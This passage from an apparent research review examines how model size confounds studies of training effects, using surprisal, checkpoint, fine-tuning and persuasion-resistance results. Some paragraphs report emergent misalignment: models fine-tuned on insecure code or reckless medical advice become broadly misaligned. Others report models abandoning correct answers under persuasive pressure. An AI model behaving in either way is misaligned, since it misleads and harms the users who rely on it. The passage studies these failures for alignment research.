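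Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a similar suite for Chinese in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*. Its five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, share an architecture, a tokenizer and 30 billion tokens of training data. Earlier work in languages such as Dutch had to compare models that differed in several of these respects, so it couldn't isolate the effect of size.

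Zhu and colleagues tested how well each model's word probabilities predict how long people spend reading each word. The table shows how much the probabilities improved predictions of total reading time, averaged over late checkpoints. Higher is better, but the numbers are only comparable within a row.

| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
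| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, and the largest did worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. Even with the training data held fixed, a researcher who tested only one kind of text could have concluded that size helps or that it hurts, depending on the text. Reading times are very different from dispositions, but a disposition such as brevity could show the same problem. Size might make little difference to short factual answers and a large difference to proofs or letters. A comparison across sizes therefore needs several kinds of task.

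### Similar stages at different speeds

Some evidence suggests that models of very different sizes develop in similar ways. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed over 1,400 checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, including those of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probabilities the models gave to words closely matched how common those words were. Later they matched how often a word follows the one before it, and then the frequencies of longer sequences. This order was the same at every size, with different training data and in three architectures. Word frequency, these sequence frequencies and a word's similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities.

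This is encouraging for studying training in small models. But the similarity concerns pretraining and individual words, and a disposition could depend on the small part of the variation that these measures leave unexplained. Michaelov and colleagues also found that larger models moved further away from the frequencies of single words and short sequences, so models of different sizes went through similar changes but still differed at the end of training.

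Models of different sizes can also reach the same stage at different points in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but early in training the models preferred "John". Accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs of the 160-million model, which used different seeds, data orders or initial weights. A researcher who compared the models at a single early step could mistake the difference in timing for a lasting difference in behaviour.

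Fine-tuning can produce a similar pattern. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. At first, the models wrote much longer answers and did worse on several tests. The 14-billion-parameter model then wrote shorter answers and improved on a wide range of subjects. The smallest model improved little or got worse, even after eight passes through the data, and its answers stayed long.

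Ren and colleagues think larger models learn the reasoning methods while smaller ones mostly copy the length of the examples. This could help explain why Sadasivan's small models picked up a style without the intended behaviour. But all four models followed the same training schedule, which may have suited the larger ones better. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have brought the smallest model to the later stage, so the experiment doesn't show that this model lacked the capacity.

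Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. In the same study, training on a number puzzle raised Qwen3-14B's score on MATH500 from 77.8% to 91.5%, but InternLM2.5-20B's only from 53.7% to 54.5%. The larger model probably gained less because it started with less mathematical knowledge.

None of this training rewarded brevity, yet it changed answer lengths by different amounts at different model sizes. Matched controls are meant to remove this kind of effect, but a control at only one size would not be enough because the effect varies with size.

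### Do larger models respond more to training?

Schreiber and Goldstein provide some of the strongest evidence that misalignment from fine-tuning increases with model size. Across 13 models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, the gap in misalignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions correlated with size at 0.67. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90.

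The first correlation is quite uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.89. It comes mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that found a non-significant trend in the opposite direction. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of design because the models came from different families. The only two open models that became misaligned with both random seeds were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

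Earlier training also mattered. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, which has had only pretraining, both have 671 billion parameters, but the average gap was 3.74 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 in the base version. Across the models, those that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted for size. They argue that insecure code erodes existing alignment, so a model that starts with more alignment can lose more of it. They acknowledge that these models may instead be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

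Resistance to persuasion is closer to a disposition that a developer would want to instil. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked models yes-or-no questions and then argued for the wrong answer over several turns. They fine-tuned each model to recognise and resist persuasive tactics, using 400 cases in which it had started with the right answer and then given it up. Separately, they gave the original model a prompt telling it to keep its correct answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that withstood the persuasion.

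| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2 | 33.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| Original model with the prompt | 41.8 | 59.5 | 24.5 | 39.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41.4 | 63.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

Larger models did not consistently gain more resistance from training. The larger Qwen model gained 30.0 points and the smaller one 2.2, but the larger Llama model gained 0.6 points and the much smaller one 2.4. The prompt produced most of the larger Qwen model's improvement without any training, so fine-tuning may mostly have made that model do by default what it could already do when prompted.

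The design makes it hard to conclude more about size. Each model trained on its own failures, so the training data differed between sizes, and no control model was trained on unrelated examples. Huang and colleagues argue that comparing the two Qwen models isolates scale because they share an architecture and training data. But they also suggest that the larger model was less resistant at first because it had received more extensive alignment training, in which case the two models differed in more than scale.

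The results for brevity are mixed too. Ling and colleagues report that their length penalty shortened outputs much less in their 1.5-billion-parameter model than in their 7-billion one. But the larger model's GSM8K answers were more than twice as long before training, so it had much more to cut. Zeng and colleagues' two models started with answers of similar length on the mathematics benchmarks, and selective anchoring cut both to about a third of that length. However, the cap on answer length may have hidden a difference between the starting models. All these figures compare trained models with their starting models, and comparing them with matched controls instead could change which size appears to respond more.
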